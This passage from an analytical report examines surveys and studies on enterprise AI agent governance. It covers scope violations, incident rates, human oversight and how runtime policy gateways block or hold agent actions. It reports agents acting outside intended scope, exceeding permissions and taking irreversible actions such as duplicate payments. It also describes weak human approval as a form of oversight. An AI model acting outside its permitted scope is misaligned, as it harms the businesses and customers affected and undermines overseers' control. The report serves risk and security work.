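Automatic blocking has even less evidence behind it, mainly the 11% that The Paypers reported from the survey for Token Security.

### Similar questions with different answers

VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports that 49% of companies said in June 2026 that they enforce scoped permissions at runtime. VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities...* gives a figure of 65% from a later wave. EMA's figure for authorisation at the moment of action, which seems to measure the same thing, is only 34%.

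Ordinary permissions probably explain much of the difference. A database rejects forbidden changes at runtime, so the insurer can truthfully tell VentureBeat that it enforces permissions. EMA asked respondents how they evaluate authorisation and offered "standing permissions" as a separate answer. The insurer would choose that answer and fall outside the 34%. EMA's question better shows whether a company can stop a duplicate payment, because standing permissions would allow one.

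The figures on shared credentials vary even more. EMA's figure is 3%, while VentureBeat reported that 45.6% of teams in the Gravitee survey use shared API keys. VentureBeat's own June survey found credential sharing somewhere among the agents at 69% of companies. The surveys differ partly in what they measured. EMA's 3% covers only companies that chose sharing as the description of their whole approach. The 32% with an unenforced identity rule presumably have some sharing too, and a single pair of agents with one key would put a company in VentureBeat's 69%. VentureBeat's measure is more useful to a risk team, because one shared key is enough to make an audit trail ambiguous.

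Respondents also answer broad questions more favourably than narrow ones. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026)). Confidence also varies with what respondents are asked about. EMA found that 48.5% were very confident about access, while another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 18% were "highly confident" in their current systems for managing identity and access.

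### Few surveys measure a complete absence of controls

According to these surveys, companies often run agents with weak controls. Few surveys measure how many companies run them with no controls at all, which would require asking each company about every type of control and counting those that answered no to all of them.

EMA's published totals aren't enough to work out what share of companies has none of the six controls in their strongest form. The most common of the six strongest answers was an enforced unique identity, at 54.5%. The share with none could be as high as 45.5%, if the other strong answers all came from companies in that 54.5%, or as low as zero, if they were spread across different companies. At most 32% can have all six, because only 32% can contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes.

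VentureBeat asks about something closer to absence, which is whether a company uses any dedicated tools for agent security.

| Wave in 2026 | Companies surveyed | Share with no dedicated tools | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 13% | 5 |
| March | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| April to May | 110 | 10% | 11 |
| June | 107 | 5% | 5 |

VentureBeat described the change from January to March as progress but warned that one in twenty enterprises still had no dedicated security for its agents. That figure represented a single respondent. It went back up to 10% in April to May, though VentureBeat worded its questions differently in the two later waves. A fair reading is that roughly one company in ten or twenty has no dedicated security for its agents. Those companies may still have ordinary permissions and logs, so the surveys don't show how many agents run with no controls.

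Only 21% of respondents to Deloitte's survey said their company had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte describes the other 80% or so as lacking mature capabilities, such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and full audit trails. This figure is the one most likely to mislead about controls on running agents, because a company with good audit trails but no real-time monitoring could belong in either group, depending on how strictly the respondent judges maturity. The fieldwork also dates from August and September 2025, according to TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges*. That was more than a year ago, and companies have since added both agents and controls.

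Figures on policies are also a poor substitute for figures on runtime controls. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 31% of respondents in the survey for Zenity had formally adopted a policy on the use of agents, and 50% had at least partly documented one. A policy enforces nothing by itself, and a company without one might still use an agent platform that blocks dangerous actions by default.

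### Out-of-scope actions and incidents

EMA found that 65% of companies had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, with 29% reporting measurable impact and 36% a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action and 1% were unsure, according to TechInformed. VentureBeat's June survey asked about security incidents and found that 18% of companies had a confirmed one and 36% a near miss, or 54% together. Among its companies with more than 1,000 employees, the total was 63%, close to EMA's 65% for companies of similar size. The agreement is encouraging but limited, because only about 36 of VentureBeat's companies were that large and the two questions cover different events. For example, an agent that overpays a customer because it misread a policy has acted out of scope, but few security teams would call that a security incident.

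In the survey for Zenity, 53% of respondents said their agents "occasionally or sometimes" exceed their intended permissions, and 8% said this never happens. Zenity's chief executive used the 8% figure to claim that scope violations are routine for nine in ten organisations. That claim counts everyone who did not answer "never", including the 39% who gave some other answer. Some of them may have chosen options like "rarely" or "don't know", which do not describe a routine event.

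Near misses are hard to interpret because they can be evidence of a working control. Suppose the claims agent tries to change a customer's bank details, the database blocks the change, and an analyst notices the attempt in the log. The insurer can then report a near miss, while an insurer with no log can honestly report no known out-of-scope actions. A company's reported rate may therefore rise when it improves its monitoring.

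"Measurable impact" is just as broad. EMA's answer option covers data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences, so a duplicate payment of $180 and the theft of a customer database would both count. According to TechInformed, the report does not break the impacts down by type or severity.

EMA argues that excessive permissions cause the incidents. EMA's report, as quoted by IT Brew, calls the widening gap between permitted and needed access "the direct mechanism" behind the 65%. This is plausible, but the headline totals cannot show it. A better test would compare companies with and without a given control.

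VentureBeat compared incident rates at companies whose agents share credentials and companies whose agents don't. Of the 74 companies with some credential sharing, 47 (63.5%) had an incident or near miss in the past year, compared with 9 of the 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own scoped identity. The difference is 23 percentage points, but the second group is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 46 points. VentureBeat calls the relationship an association. The result slightly strengthens the case for separate identities, but a larger sample could easily change it.

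### The origin of the 88% figure

The most widely repeated incident figure, that 88% of companies had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, counts suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. It comes from the survey that Opinion Matters ran for Gravitee in December 2025, though people also credit it to VentureBeat. The survey asked whether an organisation had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to AI agents, according to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026).

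Gravitee (2026) kept the word "suspected" in its original press release. By March, it had dropped the word in *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), which presents the results by industry as incidents that companies had experienced or reported. In April, VentureBeat credited Gravitee with finding that 88% "reported AI agent security incidents". The article was mainly about VentureBeat's own survey of 108 companies, which is probably how the figure came to be associated with both names. Claw Times then repeated the figure without "suspected" and said it was published in a VentureBeat analysis.

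The reported sample size also differs. Gravitee's releases give 750 respondents, while VentureBeat gives 919, with no explanation. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* wrongly credits Gravitee with the 54% from VentureBeat's June survey, and its headline counts that survey's near misses as incidents.

VentureBeat's 18% is a stricter measure than the 88% because it counts only confirmed incidents, but it comes from a survey of just 107 companies. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the 70-point difference doesn't show how many suspicions were false. Quoting the 88% without the words "experienced or suspected" would make it look like a figure for confirmed incidents.

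Gravitee's other well-known claim, that 1.5 million agents are at risk of "going rogue", is extrapolated from its survey. Respondents' companies had a mean of 36.9 agents. Gravitee multiplied this by the official estimates of how many businesses have at least 250 employees (77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK) to get 3.1 million agents, then took the share that nobody actively monitors or secures. A few companies with hundreds of agents can raise the mean substantially, and the calculation assumes that the average business resembles those that responded.

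Gravitee reports that 47% of agents are unmonitored, while CSO Online puts the share at 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of agents that companies do monitor. Gravitee's figure fits better, because 47% of 3.1 million is about 1.5 million and its figures for five industries range from 42% to 50%.

Journalists and sponsors have misreported EMA's results in similar ways. SecureWorld and IT Brew both report that 29% of the companies with an out-of-scope action suffered measurable impact. Infosecurity Magazine and TechInformed correctly report the 29% as a share of all respondents. The mistaken version would reduce the share of all companies affected to 19%. Cequence announced that companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. According to TechInformed, however, EMA asked respondents what happened to most of the pilots that did not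 reach production. The 31% is therefore the share of respondents who gave those answers, and it cannot be used as a failure rate for pilots.

### Sampling error and who takes part

If EMA had chosen its 202 respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For the 65% with out-of-scope actions:

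1. p × (1 − p) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275
2. 0.2275 / 202 = 0.001126
3. The square root is 0.0336.
4. 1.96 × 0.0336 = 0.066, or ±6.6 percentage points.

The range is therefore about 58% to 72%. The same calculation gives 28% to 41% for execution-time authorisation and 45% to 63% for VentureBeat's combined figure of 54%.

These ranges understate the real uncertainty because they cover only random sampling error and assume that every company in the population was equally likely to be sampled. VentureBeat states that its sample is self-selected and not a probability sample, and the other surveys also relied on people who were willing to answer questions about AI agents.

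In an invented example, 480 of 1,000 companies have seen an out-of-scope action. The topic interests these companies more, so 20% of them take part in the survey, compared with 10% of the others. The resulting sample has 96 affected companies and 52 unaffected ones, which gives a rate of 65%. The true rate is 48%, well outside the ±6.6 points.

The bias could also go the other way. If affected companies were half as likely as others to take part, perhaps because their lawyers advised against it, a true rate of 79% would also appear as 65%. In either case, having 20,000 respondents would reduce the margin of error to ±0.7 points but leave the bias unchanged.

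Deloitte's 21% has a calculated margin of error of only ±1.4 points, but the survey question was vague. A large sample can also overrepresent one kind of company. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 90% of companies with revenue up to $5 billion wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% of larger ones. The overall figure was 87%, so roughly 85% of respondents must have come from the smaller group. The 70% figure is therefore more relevant to a large bank.

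EMA's sample also leans heavily towards technology staff, which matters most for judging what risk teams can see. TechInformed reports that 91% of respondents worked in technology functions, so at most about 18 people could have worked in risk, compliance or audit. It also reports that 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America and 49% for organisations with 1,000 to 2,499 employees. The 53% of respondents who reported an automated inventory were therefore mostly technology staff, and their risk teams may not be able to open it.

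### Sponsors and self-reported controls

EMA recommends that companies authorise actions as they happen and build automated detection and containment before they expand their use of agents. Cequence sells a product that does much of this, the Cequence AI Gateway, which checks tool calls against policy and logs deviations. Dasher, Cequence's vice president of marketing, discusses EMA's findings in his article and ends by offering a demonstration of the product. Zenity paid for its survey and also wrote the questionnaire with the Cloud Security Alliance, but the Alliance's analysts did the analysis.

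Sponsorship does not make the numbers false. A sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions and in whether the headline reports the companies that have a control or those that lack it. Using the same data, Cequence could have accurately announced that most large companies have an automated inventory of their agents and that most enforce unique identities for them.

Influence can also enter through how survey results are interpreted. In EMA's survey, 68% of companies said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped an agent deployment. SecureWorld reports that EMA treats this as evidence that companies bring in governance late. But some of these reviews may have rightly stopped unsafe agents before launch, and the figure does not separate useful delays from needless ones.

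VentureBeat, which has no agent security product to sell, reports more favourable figures on runtime enforcement than EMA does. But it found a similar rate of incidents and near misses at large companies, and only 30% of its respondents isolate their highest-risk agents so that a failure cannot spread. The evidence that controls are partial therefore does not come only from vendors, though the exact percentages vary with who asks and how.

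All six surveys are limited by their reliance on self-reporting. Security staff have reason to overstate their controls, to reflect well on themselves, and reason to understate them, to help them ask for a larger budget. They may also not know how good their controls are. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by Rubrik, a data security company, claimed full visibility of their agents. Rubrik's own report notes that even this is probably an overestimate, according to the same article.

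An outside assessment avoids some of this. The AI Risk Quadrant, a project by independent researchers, scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on their exposure to attack, the damage they could do and their defences. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that 37% of the agents did well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm. Another 38% could complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could respond. A company using one of these agents could truthfully say in a survey that it monitors its agents, even if it couldn't stop the agent from making a payment.

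The assessment scores products as vendors supply them, so it misses any controls a company adds. Only 17% of the credits it gave for defences were independently verified. Execution isolation, one of the most important defences for limiting damage, was among the hardest to verify.

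## What studies of working deployments find

Researchers who study particular agents in use find more human supervision than the surveys suggest. Most of these researchers work at universities or AI companies, not at security vendors. They interview the people who build or use an agent, and in some cases count its actions from logs. Their samples are also biased, mostly towards well-run agents.

### Agents that reach production

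For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 engineering teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 agents that were in production or in a pilot. They conclude that companies keep working agents simple and controllable.

| Headline result | Who answered | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
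| 68% run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey respondents | Steps until the agent needs input from its user |
| 74% rely mainly on human evaluation | 31 survey respondents | Any human checking of results, before or after launch |
| 75% forgo formal benchmarks | 20 interviewed teams | Teams without a fixed set of test tasks and expected answers |

The survey questions were optional, so the first two results are based on far fewer than 86 answers. The margin of error is about ±12 points for the 68% and ±15 points for the 74%, not counting any bias in who took part.

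The 68% is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks, because Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent can run before it needs "user input", and the main users of 40% of the deployed agents were outside the company. For example, the imaginary insurer's claims agent settles a spoiled-food claim in four tool calls and then waits for the next claim. Its builder could fairly tick "four or fewer", although no employee approved the payment.

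The 74% figure has a similar problem. Respondents could select several evaluation methods, so it includes everyone who uses human checking, even alongside other methods. About half (52%) use a language model to judge the agent's answers, often in addition to human checks.

The interviews are better evidence that people keep agents under control. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and can make its own choices only within each step. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Three ran them in a sandbox or simulation, where mistakes don't harm live systems. Another agent recommends repairs to a computer system, and engineers carry them out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automated checks.

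Many of these limits are real controls. For example, a read-only agent cannot make payments, so it cannot pay a claim twice. But the teams set some limits through prompt instructions, which a model can ignore. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but reported that the agent could still get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

### Why these limits tell the second line little

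A limit built into a workflow constrains the agent, but it does not let people outside the team that built it see what the agent does. Suppose the claims department has written the $500 payment cap into its agent's code. The cap works, but the operational risk team cannot see how much the agent paid today or how often it tried to pay more than $500 unless someone logs each attempt and sends the log outside the department.

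The department can also change the limit. If an engineer raises it to $5,000, the most the agent can pay in a day rises from $1 million to $10 million. The operational risk team will hear about the change only if the company requires the engineer to report it.

Read-only access carries a different risk that is hard to see. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. An agent that reads the wrong customer's file changes no records, so only an access log would reveal the mistake. Human approval can also hide problems from the risk team. If claims handlers reject one in five of an agent's recommendations, that is useful evidence about the agent's reliability, but it may never reach the risk team.

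The lack of benchmarks also matters to a risk team. Builders without benchmarks relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and production monitoring. These methods may serve builders well, but a model validator needs a test she can repeat when the underlying model changes. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept old models running because new ones sometimes broke existing agents.

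Governance was rarely the builders' main worry. Only 29 people ranked the five kinds of challenge; 38% put technical performance first, and one person (3%) put transparency and governance first. A low rank means that other problems seemed harder, as engineers might be expected to say. Still, their answers give little reason to assume that someone has told the risk function about the agent.

The sample leans heavily towards successful projects. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network at major technology companies and expanded from there. They advertised the survey at agent-building events, on a university course and through social media. Respondents who worked on several agents had to choose either the one they knew best or the one closest to full production. The researchers acknowledge the bias and describe their study as documenting the leading edge of practice.

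A lay summary of *Measuring Agents in Production* goes further and concludes that "the best agents are deliberately simple", but the study cannot establish that because it did not compare how well simple and complex agents performed. The study is also more than a year old. The teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all since superseded, and a team with a more capable model may have relaxed its step limit.

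### How developers supervise coding agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu examined what supervision involves for the person doing it. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four kinds of oversight work.

| Kind of oversight | What developers do |
|---|---|
| A priori control | Set limits before the task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete |
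| Co-planning | Agree on a plan with the agent and divide the work into small pieces |
| Real-time monitoring | Follow the agent's logs or reasoning and stop it if it goes wrong |
| Post hoc review | Read, test and correct the finished code |

The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time, which was the practice closest to a runtime control. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that the developers thought monitoring was unnecessary because they gave their agents small, quick tasks, but the study did not test this.

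The developers talked most about post hoc review. Some were strict, and one read and approved every line of code for serious projects. But the volume of code was hard to keep up with, and the interviews revealed four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
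- trusting the agent in areas the developer does not know well

The last shortcut removes the check where it is most needed. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

Passed tests are more persuasive, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of. Suppose a coding agent rewrites part of the insurer's payment software and accidentally removes the check for duplicate claims. If no test submits the same claim twice, every test passes and the developer approves the change. An auditor would later find a record of human review but could not tell from it that the developer had looked only at the test results.

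Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because of confidentiality agreements. All 17 used agents regularly, and most worked in well-funded technology firms. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. This is plausible, but little can be inferred from 17 interviews with developers about how a claims handler supervises an agent.

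In a newer study with a different sample, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They found, similarly, that practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, and were less clear about what agents did out of view. How closely practitioners checked agents depended partly on trust and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired, so software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

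In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. This is stronger evidence that approval can fail as a control than an interview would provide, though the participants had no real money or customers at stake.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval request did not make the consequences clear, for instance because it named a script without showing what it would do. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm, because users do not report the cases where it goes well.

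*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the way companies now build agents weakens the people overseeing them. It is a position paper that draws on older research into automation, but some financial supervisors share its concern about human review.

### Anthropic's measurements of autonomy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can measure some agent activity directly. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026.

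By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping, and experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

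Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. That may be partly right, but an interruption is weak evidence that someone was guarding against harmful actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched their agents.

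The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat.

The figures for customers' agents look reassuring:

- 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
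- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic cannot see. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

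Averages over tool calls can hide the agents that matter most to a risk team. A coding agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample. The claims agent makes four calls per claim, or 8,000 a day. Two of the four calls, the payment and the email to the customer, are hard to reverse, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Half of this agent's calls would therefore be irreversible, compared with 0.8% in the sample.

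Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Runtime controls mostly concern execution, so the agent made most of the decisions that a control would check. The study excludes non-interactive use, such as an agent running overnight, although Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

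### Overstated adoption at banks

Some agents may do less than company announcements imply. In *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to take claims of AI adoption with "a pinch of salt", citing the lack of a clear definition and of any way to gauge the return on investment. An unnamed industry executive told Norman, in *AI in banks?*, that AI had become "a game of marketing".

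Adoption figures depend heavily on which answers someone adds together. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reports a survey commissioned by the AI company SoundHound, in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was "actively deploying" agents and 33% said it was running pilots. Adding the two gives 51% that had at least begun testing agents. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* covers another vendor's survey, of 150 innovation leaders at UK banks. In that survey, 91% believed agents would allow entirely new ways of designing services, but only 31% were deploying AI of any kind in core processes.

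Where banks use agents, people often remain closely involved. Finadium's *Evident* covers research by Evident, a firm that tracks AI in banking, and reports that BNY and Capital One keep humans "in the loop at every turn". Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025), in *Agentic AI's generation gap*, describe a system at the Bank of Singapore in which about ten agents draft memos on where a private client's wealth came from, cutting the work from ten days to an hour. Relationship managers still proofread each memo and submit it to their boss. A press release could accurately describe this system as ten agents carrying out due diligence, even if a risk manager would be right to call it a drafting tool.

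Mousavizadeh and Ayles also quote a calculation that helps explain the caution. If ten agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time, all ten are right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). This assumes that nobody catches a mistake along the way, which is why the proofreading matters. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* adds that banks still lack a clear framework for how agents change their risks, and will have to stick to limited, low-risk tasks until they have one.

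This evidence consists of journalism, anonymous remarks and surveys that vendors paid for. It supports scepticism about announcements but cannot show what share of them are inflated. It also gives no reason to worry less about shadow agents, because the announcements cover official projects. A risk team that built its inventory from press releases would include agents that barely work and miss unofficial ones, such as an agent a claims handler made to sort her inbox.

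### How the studies and the surveys can both be right

Pan and colleagues found that agents ran for short periods and followed fixed workflows. EMA found that 65% of companies had seen an agent act outside its scope, and only 34% authorised agents' actions as they happened. At least five explanations could reconcile these results, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

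| Explanation | How well tested |
|---|---|
| The surveys count companies and the studies count agents | Follows from arithmetic, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| The questions define supervision differently | Visible in the wording, but nobody has put both questions to the same people |
| The studies reached more careful projects | Partly tested |
| Practice changed between 2025 and 2026 | Partly tested, and cannot explain everything |
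| Companies have careful flagship projects beside many small, unrecorded agents | Conjecture |

Counting companies makes trouble look more common than counting agents does. If each agent has a probability p of acting out of scope during a year, and a company runs n agents that fail independently, the chance that it sees at least one such action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In EMA's survey, 43% of companies ran between six and 20 agents. If each of 20 agents had a 5% chance of exceeding its scope in a year, a number invented for illustration, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, almost exactly EMA's figure. With six agents, each would need a chance of about 16% to give the same result. In either case, more than four agents in five would stay within scope all year. This calculation assumes that agents fail independently, but agents at the same company probably share some faults,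 so the true rate per agent could be higher.

The same agent can look supervised or unsupervised depending on what researchers ask. The claims agent is one of the tightly limited agents that Pan and colleagues describe, but if it pays claims using standing permissions, the insurer is not part of EMA's 34%.

The best evidence that careful projects are over-represented comes from Pan and colleagues' data. When they added prototypes, research systems and retired agents to the deployed ones, the typical number of steps before user input went up. This suggests that teams tighten limits before launch, or that loosely controlled agents are less likely to reach production. The comparison is small, since the wider group has 89 answers, 60 of them from the deployed agents. The survey also covers only people willing to fill in a long questionnaire about their agent, so it cannot show much about agents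 whose makers never thought of them as projects.

The surveys and the studies disagreed even when they covered the same months, so timing does not fully explain the difference. Anthropic's data do show users letting one product run for longer in late 2025. But the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed people for Zenity in September and November 2025, while Pan and colleagues were still collecting data, and 53% of respondents already said their agents at least occasionally exceeded their permissions.

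The evidence best fits the idea that companies have flagship projects alongside many unrecorded agents, but nobody has measured this. In the survey for Token Security, 82% of respondents had discovered an unknown agent, but the published answers don't show whether those agents had weaker controls than the known ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) assumes that most unapproved agents on company laptops belong to well-meaning employees who may not know a policy exists. It also describes developers who write their own agents, which have no product name or installer for a security tool to recognise. The assumption about employees is a sensible starting point for designing a detector, but it doesn't show who actually runs such agents or how many there are.

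A company could test the idea on itself. It would use a discovery tool to find agents missing from its inventory, then compare the permissions, logs and stop functions of a random sample of them with those of a sample from the inventory. Agents that the tool also missed would remain untested, and they could well have the weakest controls.

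## How a runtime control works and why agents go live without one

The claims agent has confirmed that a customer's policy covers spoiled food and that the power cut happened. The model now writes a tool call to the payment system to send $180. In a company with a runtime control, this request goes to the control first and reaches the payment system only if the control allows it.

### One payment through the control

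1. A gateway intercepts the call. A gateway is software that stands between agents and the tools they use. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the version that Amazon's cloud business sells, which evaluates each request passing through it before the agent can use the tool.
2. The gateway identifies the agent from a token, a small piece of data that arrives with the call. In an example from AWS, the token gives the caller's name as "refund-agent" and lists its access rights, while the tool call gives an order number and an amount of 450.
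3. A policy engine, the part of the control that holds the rules, looks up those that apply to this agent and this action. Here, one rule lets the claims agent pay up to $500.
4. The engine allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The $180 goes through. The engine would block a payment of $620, and might hold one to a bank account that the customer changed yesterday.
5. The engine logs the request, the rule and the decision, and the payment system receives the call.

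In EMA's survey for Cequence, 34% of companies made this decision at the moment an agent acted. Each step depends on something the company must set up beforehand.

| Step | What has to exist | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | A place that every payment request passes | Some payments never reach the control |
| Identify | A separate identity for the agent | The log shows an employee or a shared account |
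| Look up | A written rule that software can apply | The engine has no basis for a decision |
| Decide | Someone who answers when the engine holds a payment | Held payments wait or expire |
| Log | A record that the claims department cannot edit | Nobody outside the department can verify the decision |

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a strict form of identification. The platform running the agent issues it a credential based on facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running, and the credential expires within minutes. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is piloting a control of this kind with customers.

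Translating a business rule into software can introduce mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language for writing such rules. The plain-English rule lets only a user named John process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. The Cedar version permits only amounts below $500, so John could not refund exactly $500. The same mistake at the insurer would block every valid claim for exactly the limit. Someone from the claims department should test the rule with payments of $499, $500 and $501 before it goes live.

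Holding a payment works only if someone is there to release it. In *MI9* (2025), Wang, Singhal and colleagues describe a rule for bank transfers under which a manager must approve within 60 seconds or the system escalates the case. They worked in model risk management at Barclays, but the paper gives their own views. If the insurer's rules held 1% of payments, or 20 a day, about 12 would arrive between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when nobody would be there to approve them within 60 seconds unless the insurer ran a night shift. A spoiled-food claim can wait until morning, so the insurer could set a longer limit.

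The log is more useful to an auditor if it includes the version of the rule in force. Without it, someone looking at a $900 payment from last March cannot tell whether the control failed or the limit was higher then. Oswal and Cadeddu also link each record to the one before it with a code computed from its contents, so later changes show up. A customer can export the records and check them without using the vendor's systems.

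The same control can stop the agent altogether. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the engine checks a stop switch on every request, so an order to stop takes effect at the agent's next tool call. Stopping the agent does not recover money it has already sent.

A control in the path of every payment can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues recommend refusing all actions when the control is unavailable, as do Oswal and Cadeddu. For the insurer, an hour's outage would delay about 83 payments. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an agent under such a control takes several times as much code as one without it, although later agents can reuse most of that code. The first agent is therefore more expensive to build than later ones, and it is often a pilot with a small budget.

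### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The $500 rule examines one payment at a time, so it would allow the agent to pay the same $180 claim twice. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy in a way that can take earlier actions into account:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, with its registered details such as purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed in this task.
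- s* is the action the agent proposes to take next, including its inputs.
- Σ is a set of shared facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The function returns the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, meaning that the same four inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can rerun an old decision and check it.

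Ordinary permissions are a special case of runtime control that uses only the agent and the type of action. Instructions to the model change what the agent is likely to propose, but they don't evaluate the proposed action, so they aren't runtime controls.

| Rule | What it takes into account | Does it stop a second payment on one claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permission | The agent and the type of action | No |
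| Rule on a single action | Also the inputs, such as the amount | No, because $180 is under the limit both times |
| Rule on the path | Also earlier steps in the same task | Yes, if both payments belong to one task |
| Rule using shared facts | Also other tasks and other agents | Yes, even if the customer files the claim twice |

The last two rows differ because a customer who files twice starts two tasks, and neither task's path contains both payments. To catch the second payment, the insurer would need to keep a shared list of the claims it has paid.

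In Kaptein and colleagues' example, an agent reads a database and then sends an outside email, and each action is permitted on its own. Preventing this sequence also requires a path policy, which forbids the email once the agent has read confidential data. Their version scores the email by dividing the rating of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the highest rating on the company's scale. If the insurer rates data from 0 to 4 and a claim file with medical details rates 3, an outside email scores 3/4, or 0.75, after the agent has read that file. The same email scores 0 if the agent has read only public outage reports. The insurer chooses the score at which the engine blocks the email or refers it to a person.

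Applied literally, this rule would break the claims agent, which reads a customer's file and then emails the customer on every claim. The rule would need an exception for messages about a claim sent to the address on that customer's insurance policy. Writing a useful path rule takes someone who knows the work and someone who can program the engine.

The required order of steps can also include approval by a person. Wang and colleagues describe a trading agent that researches the market, consults the client, assesses the risk and makes the trade. Each step complies with the rules on its own, but the bank requires independent approval between the analysis and the trade. Their system tracks which stage of such a sequence a task has reached, and it typically limits each pattern to fewer than ten events so that people can still audit it.

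Combining many policies creates a difficulty. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action violates at least one of n policies as

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give a score of 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine might then block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also assumes that violations are independent, although two policies about customer data will often apply to the same email. In the product from Kyvvu, where two of the three researchers work, the scores are severity ratings, not yet measured probabilities. Simple yes-or-no rules avoid most of these problems, and the researchers expect them to cover the large majority of what companies need.

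Wang and colleagues tested their system on 1,000 invented scenarios, using agent activity generated by a language model, and report a high detection rate with few false alarms. The results support the logic of path rules but do not show how much money or data the rules would save in a working company.

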